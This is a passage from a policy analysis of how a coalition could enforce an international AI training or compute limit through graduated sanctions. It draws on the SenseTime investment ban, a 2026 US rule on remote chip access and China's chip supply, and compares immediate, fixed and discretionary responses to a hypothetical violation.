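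The United States has already tried a securities ban on an AI company. On 10 December 2021, the Treasury added SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, to a list of Chinese military-industrial companies, according to Marketing-Interactive. The list is separate from the SDN list, and Americans may not invest in companies on it. SenseTime was selling about $767 million of shares in Hong Kong at the time. Three days after the listing, it postponed the sale and said it would refund the buyers, according to *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* (Lau, 2021).

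A week after that, SenseTime reopened the sale with the same price range and target (Shine's *SenseTime relaunches HK IPO after US blacklisting*). This time it excluded American investors (Ajiboye's *SenseTime Relaunches IPO Days after US Investment Ban*) and dropped its overseas cornerstone investors, who commit in advance to buy a fixed amount (Wei, 2021, *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*). SenseTime still found enough buyers. Before the ban, nine cornerstone investors, mostly state-owned funds, had committed up to $450 million (KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*). Afterwards nine cornerstone investors, again including state-backed funds, committed about $512 million (Lung and Li, 2021, *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*).

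SenseTime was a promising target for a ban on new money, since it had lost $583 million in the first half of 2021, more than twice its revenue. Yet the ban delayed its share sale by only about a week. The sale was easy to rescue because it was small. SenseTime had once hoped to raise $2 billion but had cut the target before the ban, according to The China Project's *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* (2021). The same article reports that a rival, Megvii, gave up on Hong Kong after Washington put it on an export blacklist, and applied to list in Shanghai instead. Replacing foreign money for a one-gigawatt data center would cost about 50 times as much as SenseTime was raising. A large state could afford that, as Russia could afford to protect its strategic firms, but the expense would be noticeable.

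### A ban on new computing supplies

A recent American rule has much of the structure of an AI version of the 2014 design, although it applies to Chinese companies in general and does not punish anyone for breaking an agreement. Export controls already kept the best American chips out of China, so some Chinese companies rented them in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop this. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

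Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and renting fewer does not trigger this requirement.

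The rule treats existing arrangements more harshly than OFAC did in 2014. OFAC let outstanding loans run to maturity. BIS gave data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." In effect, BIS is threatening to restrict their supply of new chips in order to control how they use the chips they already have.

A coalition could also limit the length of cloud contracts, as OFAC limited the length of loans. If a developer could rent computing for only 30 days at a time, the coalition could end its access within a month without breaking any contract, and the developer could never be sure of finishing a three-month training run. Withholding repairs would work much more slowly. If 5 percent of a developer's chips failed each year, it would still have 95 percent of them after a year.

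### Six premises

Either version would work as graduated pressure only if most of the following were true:

1. The violator depends on supplies that the coalition controls.
2. The coalition can distinguish mild violations from serious ones.
3. The harm builds slowly enough for later steps to matter.
4. The violator cannot protect itself in the time between steps.
5. The violator believes that compliance will bring relief.
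6. The members of the coalition keep enforcing the restrictions.

### Does the violator need the coalition's supplies?

China still needs American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

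The gap is also visible in satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the cooling equipment at the site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centers, to estimate its computing power. It estimates the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

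Rented chips had helped fill this gap. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that they could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Chan quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of Tencent's next models. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, got most of its access to Nvidia chips by renting. It has scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to a summary in *AI* (Parekh 2026) of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

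Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. In October, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if American companies stopped this completely. So access to these answers is a third supply that the coalition controls, besides chips and money.

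But a country can be far behind the frontier and still break a limit. If Horinger's chips ran at half speed, the site could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so a real run would probably take longer, but not long enough to change the conclusion. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run some popular models and have begun to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 such chips. Withholding American chips could keep China from training the largest models, but it could not prevent a run somewhat above a low cap.

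If the violator were American, the coalition would have little to withhold from it. Nvidia is an American company, and the largest data centers are in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so Taiwan could in theory stop the supply, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its security. An agreement led by the United States and China would therefore have much more leverage over third countries than over its two leading members.

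The coalition has even less financial leverage over a large state. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Horinger site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and Huawei owns the chips there. A debt ban would do the most harm to a private company that was losing money in a country too poor to rescue it.

### Can the coalition grade violations?

The November rule has a clear numerical threshold, and lawyers are already advising companies on how to arrange their business around it. BIS adds together the computing at data centers that operate as a single linked system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but someone trying to evade the rule could use a similar arrangement. A customer that rented 700 H100s at each of three unlinked sites would have 2,100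 in total but be under the threshold at each site. Russia may have done something similar in Ukraine by keeping its intervention just below the level that would bring new sanctions.

A more basic difficulty is that the size of a training run is a poor measure of the danger. But penalties do not have to match the danger exactly. The coalition can base them on things monitors can count, such as the days a declaration is late, the unregistered chips found, or the times a developer has exceeded the limit.

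A graduated response works only if violations that look mild usually are mild. This is true of a small overshoot at a site with inspectors inside, who can see most of what is going on, but it may not be true of a refused inspection. A mild response to a refusal would be appropriate for a developer protecting a trade secret, but it would also give a developer hiding a banned training run time to finish it.

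### How quickly the harm arrives

Pressure from the debt ban grew over several years as old loans came due. Russia was still fighting in the Donbas during those years, so the added pressure could in principle have changed what it did next. A training run takes months at most, and a site like Horinger could exceed some proposed caps within days. Penalties imposed after the run ends cannot undo the training.

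They could still limit how much the developer uses the model, because every answer takes some computing. But this restriction would weaken quickly. The cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). It falls fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches the score. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

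Suppose a coalition takes away 90 percent of a violator's computing after it has trained a banned model. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the violator can do as much work as before with the remaining 10 percent after about 11 months. At the faster early rate, it would need only about six months. The real delay would probably be longer, because some of the fall in prices comes from companies cutting their profit margins, and a developer under sanctions might not get the latest improvements. The model might also spread beyond the developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, and a coalition cannot cut off supplies to everyone who owns a gaming computer.

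This is a strong objection to using gradual pressure to enforce a training limit, but a weaker one for a compute limit. A large data center takes a long time to build, needs billions of dollars and thousands of chips, and is visible from space. If the coalition discovered an unregistered site halfway through construction, it could withhold money one month and chips the next, both before the site could do any harm. Exxon's work in the Kara Sea was a similar target because the project was years from producing oil and needed a foreign partner to continue.

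### Time to prepare

Chinese companies used the gaps in American controls much as Russian banks used the warning of March 2014. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign memory and unfinished processors in 2024 and 2025. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About a third of them (510,000) depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind that Chinese factories can already make in quantity.

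Chinese companies are also moving toward domestic suppliers. Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites. Tencent's Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. If they do, further restrictions of the same kind would do less harm, as Keerati's model suggests for Russia.

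However, replacing the supplier takes much longer than stockpiling. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply, its total output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Steps a few weeks apart would therefore give a violator time to stockpile chips but not to build its own chip industry.

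A violator may need only a few weeks to finish training. A company renting 10,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations during the 90 days that BIS allowed existing data centers. Exxon may also have used its wind-down period to finish its well in the Kara Sea. A coalition could reduce this problem by letting data centers keep serving customers during the wind-down but not train large models.

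### Would the violator expect relief?

Sanctions relief is hard to promise when the restrictions existed before the violation. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to keep an advantage over a rival. If it withheld the same chips as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement, China would have good reason to think that complying would not restore its access.

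American policy has also changed too often to give much confidence. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the system, and later approved some sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips. In November 2026 it formally abolished most of the Biden rule and introduced new restrictions in the same document. None of these changes rewarded China for keeping to a limit on AI.

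Relief given as chips would also be hard to take back. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the United States delivered them as a reward and China then broke the agreement again, Washington could refuse to repair the chips but could not switch them off unless they had a built-in control for doing so. A coalition could avoid this problem by letting China rent chips through the cloud instead, with 30-day contracts at first and longer ones after a year of good behavior. If the violations resumed, it could stop renewing the contracts.

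Sanctions relief would be easier to arrange than in 2014 in one respect, because an AI developer could meet the conditions itself. It can stop a training run, register its chips and admit inspectors, whereas Rosneft could not withdraw Russian troops from Ukraine. The coalition could promise to lift the restrictions within a fixed time after inspectors confirmed that the developer had taken these steps. Rusal got relief on similar terms after its owner reduced his stake. This promise would not work if the developer's government had ordered it to break the limit, because the developer could not choose to comply.

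### Would the coalition hold together?

A ban on chips needs the cooperation of fewer governments than a ban on money. Every rich country has investors, and SenseTime replaced its foreign ones in a week, but only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips. The November rule also covers American chips wherever they are, even inside foreign-made equipment, so it applies to a data center in Malaysia whether or not Malaysia agrees.

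This reach makes enforcement easier, but it also creates resentment. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many sales to American-owned companies there. These countries may lose business because of a dispute between two larger ones. Washington dropped the earlier licensing system after industry and American allies protested, so such complaints can have an effect. Chinese developers may also evade the rule by renting chips through proxies, which Parekh lists among the options they still have.

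An AI agreement that included both the United States and China would be harder to enforce. China has already called the November rule "economic coercion." If the same restrictions became the official penalty for a violation, each government would suspect the other of declaring violations to hold back a competitor. A neutral body with its own inspectors could reduce the suspicion, but the United States would still control most of the chips and could decide on its own whether to enforce that body's decisions. In 2014 the United States and the EU disagreed about timing and exceptions, but neither suspected the other of helping Russia or hoped to gain from the other's losses.

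### One violation, three responses

The choice between a full cut-off and gradual steps depends mostly on how much time is left. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations. A developer declares a legal run but secretly plans to use 3 × 10²⁵. It has 10,000 H100s running at half speed, so it will pass the cap on day 23 and finish on day 69. On day 30 monitors estimate that it has used 1.3 × 10²⁵. The coalition could respond in three ways:

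- **Immediate full cut-off.** On day 30 it ends the developer's cloud contracts and stops all new chips, repairs and finance.
- **Steps fixed in advance.** It stops new chips on day 30, ends the cloud contracts on day 44 if the run is still going, and stops repairs and finance on day 58.
- **Discretionary steps, as in 2014.** It stops new chips on day 30, and then its members negotiate. If they take eight weeks, as they did between July and September 2014, the cloud contracts end on day 86.

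| Response | If the developer rents all its chips | If it owns half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate full cut-off | Run stops at 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Run finishes on day 109 |
| Steps fixed in advance | Run stops at 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Run finishes on day 95 |
| Discretionary steps | Run finishes on day 69 | Run finishes on day 69 |

The full cut-off limits the run most, but it might punish a developer that was still within the cap. The chance of this is about 12 percent if the monitors' estimate could be wrong by 30 percent in either direction. The cut-off also leaves the coalition with nothing more to threaten, so a developer with 5,000 chips of its own could ignore its original target and continue to 5 × 10²⁵ without further penalty. Fixed steps would give that developer a reason to stop, because it could keep its cloud contracts by stopping before day 44.

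Discretionary steps let the members consider an honest excuse, but in this case the run ends before they agree on anything. None of the three responses stops a developer that owns half its chips. To stop such a developer, the coalition would need inspectors who could halt the run at the site, or help from the developer's own government.

The coalition could improve the fixed schedule by changing the order. In 2014 Western governments began with measures that worked slowly and kept the quick ones in reserve. For a run in progress, it makes more sense to begin with the measure that is quickest and easiest to undo. The coalition could suspend the cloud contracts as soon as the estimate passed the cap, then restore them if the developer's records showed that the run was legal. If the developer rented all its chips, the run would stop at 1.3 × 10²⁵, just as it would with a full cut-off, and the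 coalition could still threaten to withhold finance, repairs and future chips. An innocent developer would lose perhaps a week of computing, which the coalition could reimburse for about $3.4 million at a rent of $2 an hour per chip.

The best response differs for other kinds of violation.

| Violation | Most suitable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small overshoot in a declared run | Fixed steps, starting with a suspension | Monitors can act before the run ends, and penalties can rise if it happens again |
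| Late declaration | Fixed steps | Anyone can count the days |
| False declaration | Discretionary steps | Members must decide whether it was a mistake or a lie |
| Refused inspection | Fixed steps a few days apart | The operators could erase records during a long negotiation |
| Unregistered chips or an unfinished data center | Fixed steps, including a debt ban | The site still needs money and equipment |
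| Secret large run in progress | Immediate full cut-off | Each week of delay brings the model closer to completion |
| Secret large run already finished | Discretionary steps | The coalition can no longer prevent the run and has to bargain over the model |

A debt ban copied directly from 2014 would be useful in only a few of the cases in this table. It would help against an unfinished data center, but it would be too slow to stop a training run, and the SenseTime case suggests that a wealthy state could replace the money if the sum was small.

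A full cut-off against a secret run also needs stronger evidence than the other responses, because it would do the most damage if the intelligence was wrong. Governments might not want to publish that evidence, just as they did not want to show classified files to European judges after *Kadi*. They could agree beforehand on a small panel of experts from several countries to review the evidence in private and decide within a day or two.

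Once a training run has finished, the coalition has more to negotiate and less need to act quickly. It might offer to restore cloud contracts if the developer let outside experts test the model, kept its weights at a monitored site and accepted inspectors for future runs. The developer could still keep a hidden copy of the weights, so the coalition would have to judge how much relief to give in return for such promises.
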